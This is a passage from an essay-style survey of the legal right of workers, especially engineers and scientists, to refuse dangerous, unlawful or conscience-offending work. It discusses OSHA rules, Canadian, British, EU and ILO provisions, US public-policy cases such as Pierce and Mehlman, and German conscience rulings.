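The regulation also does not require employers to pay people for work they refuse, but withholding pay could still be discrimination if it treats a refuser worse than comparable employees. The Court said that the reprimands were clearly discriminatory, but it left the trial judge to decide whether withholding the six hours' pay was too. *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981), a Labor Department review of recent decisions, slightly oversimplifies by stating without qualification that employers need not pay for refused work.

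By then the case had lasted more than five years. The regular enforcement process was no quicker. OSHA had cited Whirlpool over the fatal fall and proposed a $600 penalty. Nearly five years after the accident, a review commission upheld the citation and gave the company six more months to correct the hazard.

### The conditions for refusing

Employees generally may not walk off the job because of possible hazards. They are supposed to tell the employer and, if that fails, ask for an inspection. The regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2), makes an exception when five conditions are met. MaryAnn Garrahan, who ran OSHA's whistleblower protection programmes, explained these conditions to the agency's regional offices in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)* (2016) because investigators had been getting them wrong. In the 2014 fiscal year, about 22% of the cases before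 two internal review bodies involved a possible misapplication of the regulation.

The worker must fear death or serious injury, and a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have to conclude that the danger was real. OSHA's guidance is slightly inconsistent about how soon the harm must threaten. The checklist for investigators attached to Garrahan's memo says the risk need not be "imminent", but OSHA's public advice page, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, says workers must genuinely believe that an imminent danger exists. A cautious worker would follow the public page, which is stricter.

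The worker must refuse in **good faith**, which means actually fearing the danger and not using safety as a pretext for avoiding the job or putting pressure on the employer. In Whirlpool, the trial judge found that the workers' fear was genuine, and it was easy to believe because a colleague had died twelve days before they refused.

**No reasonable alternative.** Investigators ask whether the worker could have done a different task, or could easily have done the same one more safely. Deemer and Cornwell could have used the mobile platforms, but their foreman had told them to work on the screen. An employer can satisfy the law by offering safe alternative work, without admitting that the original task was dangerous. A worker who turns down the offer will probably lose the law's protection.

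Investigators had gone most plainly wrong on the condition that the worker had **insufficient time to use the regular channels**. They had dismissed complaints simply because the worker had not called OSHA. Garrahan replied that the Supreme Court's test is whether there was time to call. An investigator should first find out whether the worker called federal or state OSHA and, if not, whether there was time when the worker reasonably could have.

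Her examples show how short that period can be. A man who worked with lead-contaminated waste arrived one day to find that his employer had switched to protective suits made of a different material, which he reasonably believed did not meet the rules. He asked for an old suit, was told no, refused his usual duties and lost his job. Another employer told a labourer to drive a forklift, which he said nobody had trained him to do, and dismissed him about ten minutes later. A pipefitter was welding inside a building when the power failed and left him in the dark. Investigators held it against all three that they had not made a call, without checking whether they had had time.

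Before refusing, the worker must, where possible, have asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer must have failed to do so. Someone who quietly avoids a dangerous task, as Engineer Y avoided the suspect prints, would therefore have great difficulty meeting the legal test. OSHA also advises workers to tell the employer that they won't do the work until the hazard is corrected, and to stay at the worksite until ordered to leave.

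A worker who suffers retaliation has 30 days to complain to OSHA. After that, the worker has little control over the case, because only the Labor Department can take an employer to court under section 11(c).

Asking the employer for a correction also helps because section 11(c) separately protects employees who raise safety concerns, so a worker can lose on the refusal and still win on the earlier complaint. In one of Garrahan's examples, a maintenance man at a food factory had often objected to opening a silo while sugar was passing through it, because this stirred up dust. One day he felt ill, refused, and was suspended. A doctor then diagnosed an illness caused by inhaling dust, and the employer dismissed him the day after he handed over the diagnosis. The investigators had concentrated on the warnings and the refusal, and missed that reporting a work-related illness might also be protected.

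### Whose danger counts

The general American rule protects a refusal only if the danger threatens the person who refuses. The regulation covers an employee who will not "expose himself" to the hazard, and Stewart described it as allowing workers to avoid grave dangers "to their own safety". An engineer in an office who refuses to release a faulty design is not exposed to the hazard, so the rule does not protect her, however many people the product might kill. Nor would it have protected the engineers who objected to an unsafe product in NSPE's Case 65-12, or Allan McDonald before the Challenger launch.

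In practice, it can be hard to tell whether the law protects a refusal. In another of Garrahan's examples, a machine operator asked for someone to walk alongside the machine because it had large blind spots and he feared hitting pedestrians or co-workers. The employer replied that no other operator had such help. The operator refused to work without it, and OSHA eventually dismissed his complaint, finding that he had no reasonable fear of death or serious injury. Garrahan does not say whether it mattered that the danger was mostly to other people.

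Congress has gone further in transport, where it also lets some workers refuse work that endangers the public. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* summarises the main statutes. A seaman may refuse duties that he reasonably fears would seriously injure him, other seamen or the public. A commercial truck driver may refuse to drive if he reasonably fears that the vehicle's condition will seriously injure him or the public. Both must first have asked the employer to correct the problem. Congress presumably included the public because a truck with bad brakes is at least as dangerous to people in the cars ahead as to its driver.

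The provision closest to an engineer's situation is in the statutes for railway and public transit workers. These employees may refuse to work in hazardous conditions, and may also refuse to authorise the use of safety-related equipment, track or structures that present an imminent hazard. They must act in good faith, have no reasonable alternative, and warn the employer where possible. They must also reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury and no time to remove it by other means. A railway inspector who refuses to pass a cracked bridge may therefore be protected even though he will never be on the train. The general rule offers no comparable protection to an engineer who refuses to approve a cracked road bridge, a difference that has more to do with which industries Congress legislated for than with the number of people at risk.

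These transport laws and several others also protect some employees who refuse to break the law, which is a separate ground of refusal.

Canadian rules tend to be broader, though they vary by province. Nova Scotia Labour and Advanced Education's *The Right to Refuse* says that an employee there may refuse work that is dangerous or unhealthy to anyone at the workplace. British Columbia goes furthest by making refusal a duty, whereas elsewhere it is only a right. *Pandemic dangers*, a guide for employers by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, explains that workers in British Columbia must not do work if they have reasonable cause to believe that it creates an undue hazard to any person, including someone who is not a worker.

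| Rule | Whose danger counts | How serious it must be |
|---|---|---|
| US, general rule | The worker's own | Death or serious injury |
| US, seamen | The seaman, other seamen or the public | Serious injury |
| US, truck drivers (vehicle condition) | The driver or the public | Serious injury |
| US, railway and transit workers | Not limited to the worker | Imminent death or serious injury |
| Ontario, equipment | The worker or another worker | Likely to endanger |
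| Nova Scotia | Anyone at the workplace | Dangerous or unhealthy |
| British Columbia | Any person | Undue hazard |

The wording of the British Columbia rule could cover an engineer who refuses to complete a design that would endanger the public. But the rule was written with building sites and workshops in mind, so this would be a bold use of it, and an engineer would be unwise to rely on it without legal advice. Anyone who refuses work on an AI system because they fear it will harm the public faces the same difficulty.

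### Ontario's procedure

Ontario tries to settle on the spot whether a worker is right to refuse, whereas American law mostly decides this afterwards. The Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* describes a two-stage procedure.

A worker who refuses a task because she has reason to believe it is likely to endanger her must immediately report the refusal and her reasons to her supervisor or employer. She then waits in a safe place near her workstation. The employer must investigate at once in the presence of the worker and either a health and safety representative or another worker whom the workforce or its union has chosen for the purpose. If this resolves the matter, she goes back to work.

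If it doesn't, she may continue to refuse, but she now needs reasonable grounds to believe the danger remains. Somebody must then call in a government inspector, who investigates, consulting both sides, and gives a written decision. An inspector who finds a likely danger typically orders the employer to remedy it. If the inspector finds none, the worker is expected to return to the task.

Unlike the American rule, Ontario's does not require a risk of death or serious injury. It also sets a lower standard for the worker at the first stage than at the second, so that someone with an honest worry can stop and have it checked before she has to defend it. A worker who was sincerely mistaken about a valve would probably lose an hour or two in Ontario, but in the United States she could lose her job if a court later found the mistake unreasonable.

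The ministry considers a refusing worker to be still at work during the first stage and entitled to her normal pay. While everyone waits for the inspector, the employer may give her reasonable alternative work. The employer may not dismiss, discipline or threaten a worker for using the procedure.

The employer may offer the refused task to someone else in the meantime, but it must tell the second worker, in front of a worker representative, that a colleague has refused the work and why. The second worker has the same right to refuse. This duty bears on the argument that somebody else will do the task anyway, because a refuser is often easy to replace only when the replacement knows nothing about the objection. An informed replacement may also refuse, or may at least do the job more carefully. The American regulation does not require employers to inform the replacement, and at Whirlpool the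 foreman could have sent another man up onto the screen that night without telling him why the first two had refused.

Some workers, including police officers, firefighters, prison staff and health care workers, have only a limited right to refuse dangerous work. Their refusal may endanger others, and danger is a normal part of some of these jobs. The right is also mostly limited to danger at the workplace. A worker may refuse to use a machine or tool that endangers her or another worker. If the danger comes from the physical condition of the workplace, it must generally be to the worker herself, unless the condition also breaks safety law. A worker cannot use this right to refuse work on a design because it would hurt customers.

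### Britain, the EU and the ILO

Two sections of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protect people who withdraw from danger at work. *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 100* (1996) makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for leaving the workplace, or refusing to return to it, when faced with danger that the employee reasonably believed to be "serious and imminent" and could not reasonably have been expected to avert.

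Section 44 covers lesser punishments, which the Act calls detriments. It once protected only employees. On 31 May 2021, *Employment Rights Act 1996 (Protection from Detriment in Health and Safety Cases)* (2021), a government order, extended it to workers, a wider legal category that includes many people in casual jobs. The government made the order after a union challenged the narrower rule in the High Court.

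The barrister Tom Bourne-Arton, in *Can an employee refuse to come to work*, explains that tribunals ask whether the employee really held the belief and whether it was reasonable. The danger does not have to come from the workplace. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, section 44 also protects people who take appropriate steps to protect others from serious and imminent danger. That could help an engineer who shuts down a machine as it begins to fail, but it would help much less with a design that might kill somebody in three years, because that danger is not imminent.

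British safety law may not protect a worker who refuses to travel to a dangerous place. *Hazard or Hardship* (Hilgert, 2013), a study of refusal rights around the world, describes the case of Richard Gizbert, a London-based correspondent whom ABC News dismissed after he declined a war-zone assignment. He won compensation for unfair dismissal, later reduced on appeal to £60,000, but he could not rely on safety law. The tribunal reasoned that his place of work was London and that he was in no danger because he had chosen not to go to the war zones. On this reasoning, a worker who refuses to go is less well protected than one who goes and then leaves because of the danger.

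The British sections reflect Article 8 of the EU's Framework Directive 89/391, which requires member states to protect workers who leave their workstation or a dangerous area when there is serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. It also protects workers who act to deal with a serious and imminent danger to themselves or others when they cannot reach their superior, unless they act carelessly or negligently.

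Article 13 of Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, uses a similar test. Workers who withdraw from a situation they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health must be protected from "undue consequences", in accordance with national conditions and practice. Fifty-nine countries had ratified the convention by August 2012. In a 2009 ILO survey, 42 countries reported national laws with a test of serious or imminent danger, and Hilgert notes that half of these countries had not ratified the convention.

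Hilgert, a labour scholar, argues that this model is a poor one because it turns a worker's protest about conditions into a technical question about the size of a hazard, which an official then answers. The Canadian version also requires the worker to be close to the hazard, so it does not protect people who object to the design of a plant or the choice of its equipment, which are decisions that engineers make. Without some threshold, any disagreement about safety could stop production, but the threshold does not have to be as high as a danger of death, and Ontario manages with a lower one.

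### Who uses the right, and with what result

Canadian studies collected by Hilgert found that most refusals of dangerous work came from union members. Robert Hebdon found that workers without a union made only 16% of the 297 refusals that Ontario's authorities investigated in 1987–88. Eric Tucker had found 9% among 139 refusals in 1983–84. In Quebec, Marc Renaud and Chantal St-Jacques looked at about 1,200 refusals between 1981 and 1985. Non-union workers were 72% of the working population but made 2.9% of the refusals, so union members were nearly ninety times as likely to refuse.

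Some of that gap must come from the kinds of work involved, since unions were strong in industries such as mining and heavy manufacturing, where there was more dangerous work to refuse, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of ninety. Tucker's explanation was that workers use the right only if they already have some power of their own, such as a union that will defend them afterwards. If he is correct, engineers and scientists without a union are less likely to use it.

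Even strong protection may not be enough to get workers to refuse dangerous work. Garry Gray spent five months working in a large unionised factory in Canada that employed a full-time safety representative and described safety as a top priority. He was once asked to climb a fifteen-foot stack of pipes on the back of a lorry. He thought it was dangerous, but a co-worker who had been a miner in Poland thought it was "not that bad". Gray found that workers avoided refusing because it meant a confrontation.

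Employers have worried that unions would use safety refusals to put pressure on them in pay disputes. Hebdon and Hyatt (1998), in *The Effects of Industrial Relations Factors on Health and Safety Conflict*, tested this on 10,193 Ontario bargaining units. They found that refusals and safety complaints were more common where relations between union and management were hostile, but they found little evidence of concerted harassment. Hostile relations might also go with worse conditions or less trust in management's assurances, so this link is not strong evidence of abuse.

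*When Can an Employee Refuse Unsafe Work and Expect to Be Protected* (Harcourt and Harcourt, 2000) analysed 272 decisions by Canadian arbitrators and labour boards about workers punished for refusing unsafe work. To be protected, workers had to satisfy many rigid conditions, and the decisions seemed to rest on the idea that safety is management's business and that production depends on obedience. These were disputes that nobody had managed to settle, so they probably make the right look weaker than it is in ordinary workplaces where a supervisor fixes the hazard when a worker objects.

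Less information is available about the United States. OSHA closed 165 complaints in fiscal year 2014 and 138 the next year because the refusal was unprotected. These made up between 3% and 4% of the section 11(c) complaints it closed administratively. Garrahan does not count the refusals that succeeded. Hilgert reports two audits by the Labor Department's inspector general, which covered all kinds of section 11(c) complaints. The 1997 audit found that 67% of complainants had lost their jobs and that the department's lawyers had been slow to act on 81% of the cases referred to them. None of the settlements examined was reported to include correcting the hazard. In the 2010 audit, fewer than 3% of cases led to reinstatement.

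The COVID-19 pandemic tested these rights on an unusually large scale, because it made ordinary workplaces dangerous within a few weeks. Ontario's labour ministry received 266 notices of work refusals between March and May 2020. By June it had upheld one COVID-related refusal, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met*. The ministry also received about 4,600 COVID-related safety complaints over the same three months. Global News obtained combined figures for Ontario and Quebec, which showed more than 5,700 complaints and only 23 refusals that met the provincial criteria.

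Inspectors upheld only one in 266 refusals, but that doesn't mean they found the other workplaces safe. A ministry spokesperson said that a formal refusal must concern a danger in the conditions a worker currently faces. When a case did not meet the requirements, or came from a worker with only a limited right to refuse, the ministry handled it as a complaint. Employers had also settled some disputes before an inspector became involved. The Ontario Federation of Labour nevertheless accused the ministry of failing to protect workers. The ministry had issued 23 stop-work orders related to COVID-19, so inspectors halted work far more often than they upheld refusals.

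## The legal right to refuse unlawful or unprofessional work

Workplace safety law rarely helps an engineer who refuses a task because it would endanger other people. She may have a better claim if the task would also break a law or her profession's code. Courts in many American states forbid employers to dismiss people for some such refusals, and New Jersey and California have statutes that expressly mention refusal.

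### The public-policy exception

Courts recognize a public-policy exception to at-will employment, which lets an employee sue an employer who fired her for a reason that conflicts with a clear public policy. Such a policy is a standard the state has already adopted for the public's benefit, usually in a statute.

The early cases mostly involved crimes. In 1959 a California court let an employee sue over his dismissal for refusing to give false answers to a legislative committee. In 1980 the state's highest court did the same for a man who said Atlantic Richfield had dismissed him for refusing to join an illegal price-fixing scheme. Other states were less willing to allow such suits. Alabama recognised no exception to at-will employment in 1977, even for an employee who said she had lost her job for refusing to falsify medical records, according to the survey of earlier cases in the New Jersey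 Supreme Court's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980).

Texas judges made no exception to at-will employment until the Texas Supreme Court decided *Sabine Pilot Service, Inc. v. Hauck* (1985). Michael Hauck was a deckhand whose daily duties included pumping out the bilges, where dirty water collects at the bottom of a boat. He saw a placard on board saying that it was illegal to pump bilges into the water, and he refused to do it after a Coast Guard officer confirmed this by phone. He said the company fired him for refusing. The company said it fired him for other failings, such as refusing to swab the deck and man a radio watch.

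The court let Hauck take his claim to trial, but it kept the exception very narrow. The act must carry criminal penalties, and the employee must prove that refusing it was the "sole reason" for the dismissal. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, noted in a later case against a drug company that an employer who also had a legitimate reason is not liable. This rule is harsh for engineers, because someone who has argued about a task for weeks has probably missed a deadline or annoyed a manager, and either could count as a legitimate reason. Washington State is more generous. Once an employee there shows that the dismissal may have violated public policy, the employer must prove that it had another reason.

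In Texas, an employee who refuses a task must also have suspected at the time that it was illegal. James Gauthier worked at a Goodyear plant in Beaumont that had a hydrocarbon leak in June 2021. A human resources manager asked whether he would change his written statement about the leak, and he refused. Goodyear dismissed him that week, saying he had failed to report the leak and had fabricated work orders to hide it. Gauthier argued that the company had wanted his help to escape a regulatory fine. But he admitted this had occurred to him only later, and the Fifth Circuit rejected his appeal in *Gauthier v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (2025).

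Texas allows punitive damages, on proper proof, when an employee is fired for refusing to perform an illegal act, according to Justia's summary of *Safeshred, Inc. v. Martinez, III* (2012).

### Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical

Grace Pierce, a physician, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey as an at-will employee. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. Patients in Europe already took loperamide with the same concentration of saccharin, but the team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. Developing a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months.

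By 28 March everyone on the team except Pierce had decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently because the marketing division told them to. The team next had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval before testing the drug on people. Pierce objected in a memorandum on 21 April. On 9 May she told her supervisor, Dr Pasquale, that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it.

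Pasquale took her off the project and asked her to choose others. This partly accommodated her, and her salary would not have changed, but after a meeting on 16 June she believed that the company was demoting her and considered her unfit for promotion. She resigned the next day in a letter that did not mention loperamide, and then sued.

The trial judge dismissed her case before trial, so on appeal the New Jersey Supreme Court had to read the facts in her favour. It assumed that she had lost her job solely because of the dispute over the drug, but still ruled against her by six votes to one.

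The same judgment created New Jersey's public-policy exception. Justice Pollock wrote that an employer may not dismiss someone for declining an act that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". He said such a mandate could come from legislation, administrative rules, court decisions and, in some cases, a professional code of ethics. He also accepted that a professional's code may oblige her to refuse an employer's instructions, and Pierce seemed to be in that position.

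She lost partly because she relied on the oath. The passage she cited promises to treat patients for their good and "never do harm to anyone". The court found this too general to forbid laboratory research that involved no tests on people and could not lead to any without the FDA's approval. She cited no statute or more detailed code, and did not claim that the work would be malpractice.

Pierce's judgement of the risk did not help her either, because she had stated it so cautiously. She testified that she didn't know whether the saccharin was unsafe and that the question was "controversial". She accepted that Pasquale was entitled to his opinion, and her lawyer did not plan to call experts to show that the formula was dangerous. The court concluded that two doctors had disagreed and that Pierce wanted the law to make the company follow her view. It predicted "chaos" in drug research if a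 single doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued.

Pollock said harm need not be imminent for an employee to refuse work. But nobody was at risk when Pierce stopped work, and she had never claimed that preparing the application was itself unethical. He said the case would have been far different if the FDA had rejected the drug and Ortho had insisted on testing it on people anyway.

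Justice Pashman, the lone dissenter, replied that Pierce had wanted only to stop working on the drug herself, not to veto the project, and that Ortho had reassigned staff and continued. He also doubted that the FDA would have caught the problem, since it might never have learned that a safer version was possible. The proposed formula had 44 times the concentration of saccharin then permitted in a soft drink. He named four codes on human experiments that Pierce could have cited, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the Nuremberg Code. He thought it unfair for the court to announce a new rule and give her no chance to argue her case under it.

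Pashman was surely right about the veto. The majority treated a refusal to take part as a power to stop the project, which would be true only if nobody else could do the work. The majority's point about the evidence is harder to answer, since a court will struggle to protect a refusal over a risk that the refuser herself calls debatable. But an unresolved doubt about a drug for infants can be a good moral reason not to work on it, even if the law does not protect the refusal. The court added that employees remain free to refuse projects they think unethical, but this freedom gives them little protection if the employer may dismiss them for using it.

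### Statutes that protect refusal

In 1986 New Jersey's legislature passed the Conscientious Employee Protection Act, which built on the *Pierce* decision. Most of the Act concerns disclosing wrongdoing, but one clause forbids retaliation against an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in any activity, policy or practice" that she "reasonably believes" is illegal, fraudulent or criminal. The clause also covers practices she reasonably believes are "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on health, safety, welfare or the environment.

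The New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998) shows how much legal protection can help a scientist. In September 1989 Myron Mehlman, Mobil's director of toxicology, spoke in Tokyo to managers of the company's Japanese subsidiary. One of them told him that their regular petrol contained 5.7 or 5.8% benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. Mehlman told them to reduce it or stop selling the petrol. When he got home, Mobil barred him from his laboratory and within weeks dismissed him, supposedly for using company resources to help his wife's publishing business. A jury awarded him about $6.9 million, roughly half of it in punitive damages.

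Mehlman had objected to a practice rather than refused a task, but the clause covers both. He had more trouble showing what public policy Mobil had violated, since the Japanese government did not yet ban petrol with that much benzene. The court relied mainly on a Japanese Petroleum Association guideline that limited benzene to less than 5%. The association's members considered themselves bound by the guideline, which reflected a scientific consensus that Mobil did not dispute. Two dissenting justices said that a private association's rule was not public policy and compared Mehlman to Dr Pierce. Their comparison overlooks that Pierce had called saccharin controversial, whereas Mobil offered nothing to contradict Mehlman's evidence that so much benzene was dangerous.

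The court also explained that an employee needs an objectively reasonable belief that the practice is illegal, fraudulent or harmful to the public, and that it probably conflicts with a recognised source of public policy. She need not know which source when she speaks up, because the Act was not meant "to make lawyers out of conscientious employees". A judge later decides whether the policy exists. She must also show that her objection or refusal helped to cause the punishment. The law firm Seyfarth lists only a causal connection among the requirements, so she does not have to prove that her objection or refusal was the sole reason, as an employee in Texas must.

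Other New Jersey cases indicate the Act's limits. A court allowed a company lawyer to pursue his claim after he objected to using a competitor's improperly obtained trade secrets, which suggests that Engineer Y might also have had a claim after speaking up about the suspect prints. A doctor with about 300 patients at a veterans' home lost after refusing to treat people who needed immediate care. A blood-bank supervisor who destroyed blood samples, allegedly to protest poor identification practices, lost because the hospital had dismissed her for destroying them.

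California's rule gives less protection to employees who wrongly believe that work is unlawful. Under section 1102.5(c) of the state's Labor Code, an employer may not punish someone for "refusing to participate" in work that "would result in a violation" of a statute, rule or regulation. The section does not mention reasonable belief. Oncidi explains in *Employee Failed To Present Sufficient Evidence At Trial To Support Retaliation Claim* that the employee has to show that the activity actually would break a rule. Patrick Nejadian, a former employee of Los Angeles County, won almost $300,000 from a jury in a case that relied partly on this provision, but an appeal court overturned the award in 2019 for lack of evidence. Under *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the employee must identify both the activity and the specific rule. The judge decides whether the activity would violate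 that rule before the jury considers whether the employer retaliated.

An employee who reports a suspected violation has less to prove. For disclosures, Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation, and it covers reports to a manager as well as to a government agency. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly thinks that a product breaks a regulation may therefore be protected if she reports it but not if she refuses to work on it. She would be wise to report her concern in writing before she refuses, so that she has a second claim if a judge later disagrees with her about the law.

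| Rule | What the task must involve | What the employee must show |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, court-made | A crime | She at least suspected the act was illegal, it was, and refusing it was the sole reason for dismissal |
| New Jersey, court-made | A breach of clear public policy | A specific source of that policy |
| New Jersey, statute | Illegality, fraud or a breach of clear public policy | An objectively reasonable belief |
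| California, statute | A breach of a statute, rule or regulation | The task would actually cause the breach |

### What a professional code adds

When a professional code requires an engineer to refuse, she has a better answer to a manager than a personal objection would give her. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, engineers "shall not complete, sign, or seal" plans that do not meet applicable engineering standards. A seal is the stamp a licensed engineer uses to take responsibility for a design. If the employer insists, the code requires the engineer to notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

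The engineer in the power-plant case had to consider his licence as well as the code. His superior believed that burning the coal with limestone would remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide and satisfy the regulations. The engineer disagreed, and asked the state's engineering registration board what might happen if he prepared a permit that violated the regulations. The board replied, based on the limited information he gave, that his licence could be suspended or revoked. He refused to prepare the permit, and the department authorised it without him.

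NSPE's ethics board approved of his asking. It also held that he had no duty to report the matter, because the press had covered it and state authorities were already investigating. Its reasoning about withdrawal is muddled, because it said that withdrawing from further work would have been unethical but ended by praising his "decision to disassociate himself" from the project. The most sensible reading is that he should refuse to issue the permit and keep defending his findings, but should not quietly hand the file to someone else.

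The board demanded less of the defence engineer in Case 82-5, who had a right to persist but no duty to do so. It reasoned that wasted public money is a matter for his own conscience if nobody is in danger, and it warned that he might lose his job if he persisted.

In Case 84-5, a client would not pay for a full-time representative at a dangerous construction site, and the engineer went ahead with the project anyway. The board said he should have insisted on a representative or refused to continue. In a later case described by NSPE, a supervisor at a computer-chip factory wanted quality control to let more defective chips through and leave customers to claim under the warranty. Because there was no apparent danger to the public, the engineer only had to state his concerns and ask that they be passed on to senior management.

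These opinions do not bind an employer unless a court accepts the professional rule as public policy, as the Colorado Supreme Court did in *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996). Diana Mariani was a certified public accountant at Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado. She objected to several of its accounting practices and was then asked to describe the benefits of merging with its sister companies in New Mexico and Nevada. She could find none, since both were insolvent. By her account, her supervisor told her that she would lose her job if she did not come up with some benefits. The company dismissed her in February 1991, citing a restructuring.

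Mariani relied on a state accountancy board rule that forbids accountants to "knowingly misrepresent facts" or subordinate their judgement to others. The company argued that ethical codes are too vague to give employers fair warning. The court answered that this rule was clear enough and served the public, who depend on honest accounts. The legislature had also set up the board and declared that high professional standards were in the public interest. Accountants who broke the rules could face discipline. The court ordered a new trial.

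The court would accept a code provision only if it protects the public and not merely the profession, goes beyond technical matters, and clearly requires or forbids a particular act. Judges must also weigh the provision against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions. The NSPE rule on sealing plans would probably meet these tests where a state has adopted something like it, but the line encouraging sustainable development, on which the intern Wasser relied, almost certainly would not. Some states are stricter. California's highest court held in 1992 that judges may not declare public policy without a basis in the constitution or a statute.

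The company also argued that Mariani had only objected and never refused. The Colorado Supreme Court replied that a person can refuse simply by not doing the work, provided the employer knew or should have known that the person believed it was illegal. Engineer Y, who told nobody, would fail that test.

### Working without a licence

Scientists and software engineers usually hold no licence, so they can rarely tell a manager that the state might end their careers for doing a task. They are also easier to replace. Any competent colleague can take over an unlicensed programmer's work, but when the law requires a licensed engineer's seal, the employer has fewer people to turn to, and each of them could also lose their licence.

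They may belong to a professional society with its own code, but a voluntary code lacks much of what persuaded the Colorado court, including a board created by statute with power to discipline. Such a code might still count in New Jersey, because *Pierce* refers to a profession's "recognized" code and does not require a licence. Even there, a general duty to avoid harm would probably fail, as the Hippocratic oath did in *Pierce*.

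A licence is not enough by itself to protect an employee who refuses work. Pierce was a doctor and lost her case. In Colorado, a nurse who refused to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for patients also lost, because the licensing statute she cited stated only general principles. Sometimes an employee can refuse work because she lacks the licence it requires. A New Jersey court allowed a claim by an X-ray technician who said her employer had dismissed her for refusing to perform catheterizations, which the law did not permit technicians to do. An unlicensed engineer could make a similar argument if her employer told her to approve plans that only a licensed engineer may approve.

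For most scientists, the *Mehlman* case is the better model. The court relied on a numerical limit and on evidence that exceeding it was dangerous, although Mehlman had also listed a toxicologists' code of ethics among his sources. A software engineer whose manager tells her to falsify safety data for a regulator can also cite a specific law, and would have a reasonable claim in most of these states. If he tells her to release a lawful product that she thinks is too risky, she needs an outside standard that the product fails.

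Such standards tend to be set late. One of the dissenters in *Mehlman* pointed out that petrol sold in the United States could contain up to 5% benzene until the early 1990s, and that in 1989 the policy against it was still emerging. People who work on new technology often see a danger before there is a rule about it, when they have the least legal support for refusing.

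## The legal right to refuse lawful work that offends conscience

If a task breaks no law or professional rule and puts nobody at the workplace in danger, an engineer who refuses it can appeal only to her conscience. Courts are most cautious about this ground, but several legal systems give it some weight. German labour law gives it the most, and German courts have ruled on a refusal by scientists. American law protects beliefs that count as religious, and British law also protects some philosophical beliefs. The European Convention on Human Rights sets a fairly low minimum for most of Europe.

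### The anti-nausea drug

In the 1980s a pharmaceutical company in West Germany was developing a drug against nausea and vomiting, which cancer treatment often causes. According to a company document, the market would be much larger if the drug also worked against radiation sickness, whether from radiotherapy or nuclear war. Doctors in the company's research department feared that armies would give the drug to irradiated soldiers to keep them fighting, and that this might make nuclear war look easier to wage. They refused to work on it, and the company dismissed them.

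The Federal Labour Court ruled on 24 May 1989, in case 2 AZR 285/88, that an employer who knows of an employee's sincere conflict of conscience must take it into account when assigning work. The judges listed three things to weigh: whether the employee should have expected such work when signing the contract, how badly the business needed this particular person to do it, and how many similar conflicts were likely to follow. Even if the employer could not fairly insist on the task, it might still be able to dismiss the employee if it had no other work to offer. The court sent the case back to the regional labour court without deciding whether the company could dismiss the employee.

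Unlike Grace Pierce in New Jersey, who lost partly because she would not say that her drug was dangerous, the German doctors did not have to prove that a war was likely or that any army would buy their drug. An outsider might find their objection odd, since the drug was mainly for cancer patients and irradiated soldiers need treatment too. A German court does not have to settle that argument, because it asks how strongly the objection binds the person who holds it.

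The court had already accepted conscientious refusals in 1984. TH Wildau's lecture notes, *Pflichten des Arbeitnehmers/Rechte des Arbeitgebers*, list several employees who won such cases, including a printer who had refused military service and would not print material glorifying war, and a Catholic pharmacy assistant who would not sell contraceptives. But the moral theologian Dieter Witschen, in *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit*, found it surprising that German courts so rarely applied freedom of conscience outside military service, given that the constitution guarantees it without express limits.

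### The German test

The court set out its reasoning most fully in Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011). A Muslim man who had worked for a retail company since 1995 was employed there as a general shop assistant. He stocked the drinks section for a time, then moved to fresh food at his own request. In February 2008, after he had been ill several times, the company ordered him back to drinks. He refused because he believed that his faith forbade him to help sell alcohol, even by stocking it. In early March the company dismissed him, first with immediate effect and then, as a precaution, with notice.

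A regional court struck down the immediate dismissal but upheld the one with notice. The Federal Labour Court set aside that second finding and sent the case back. Its reasoning comes down to four questions:

1. Does the employee have a serious conflict of conscience?
2. Is the instruction fair in spite of it?
3. Does the employer have other work that would avoid the conflict?
4. If it has none, may it dismiss an employee who has done nothing wrong?

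To show a serious conflict, the employee must explain it and make clear that he regards the moral rule as absolutely binding. He must also state exactly which tasks it rules out, so that the employer knows what work it can still assign him. The judges do not assess whether the belief is correct or important. They conceded that this worker's reading of Islam might not match the prevailing teaching, and that it was perhaps inconsistent of him to accept products containing alcohol in a chemically altered form, but they did not hold either point against him. They also did not hold it against him that he had stocked alcohol before, since he said it had troubled him more and more and he had asked in 2007 to move. An engineer who has worked on a missile for a year could presumably also develop a valid objection, but she should expect to explain what changed.

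Whether an employer's instruction is fair depends on the balance between two constitutional rights, the employee's freedom of conscience and the employer's freedom to run its business. An employer will often be acting unfairly if it insists on an order that conflicts with a fundamental belief the employee cannot set aside. The employer may still ask for a little notice to reorganise, and in some circumstances may require the employee to set the belief aside briefly.

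The order also remains binding until the employee discloses the conflict. Engineer Y, who filed away the suspect prints and said nothing, would therefore have breached the contract under German law, even if the objection was sincere. An employee who speaks up only after receiving the order is in a much better position, because the employer may then have to reconsider the order.

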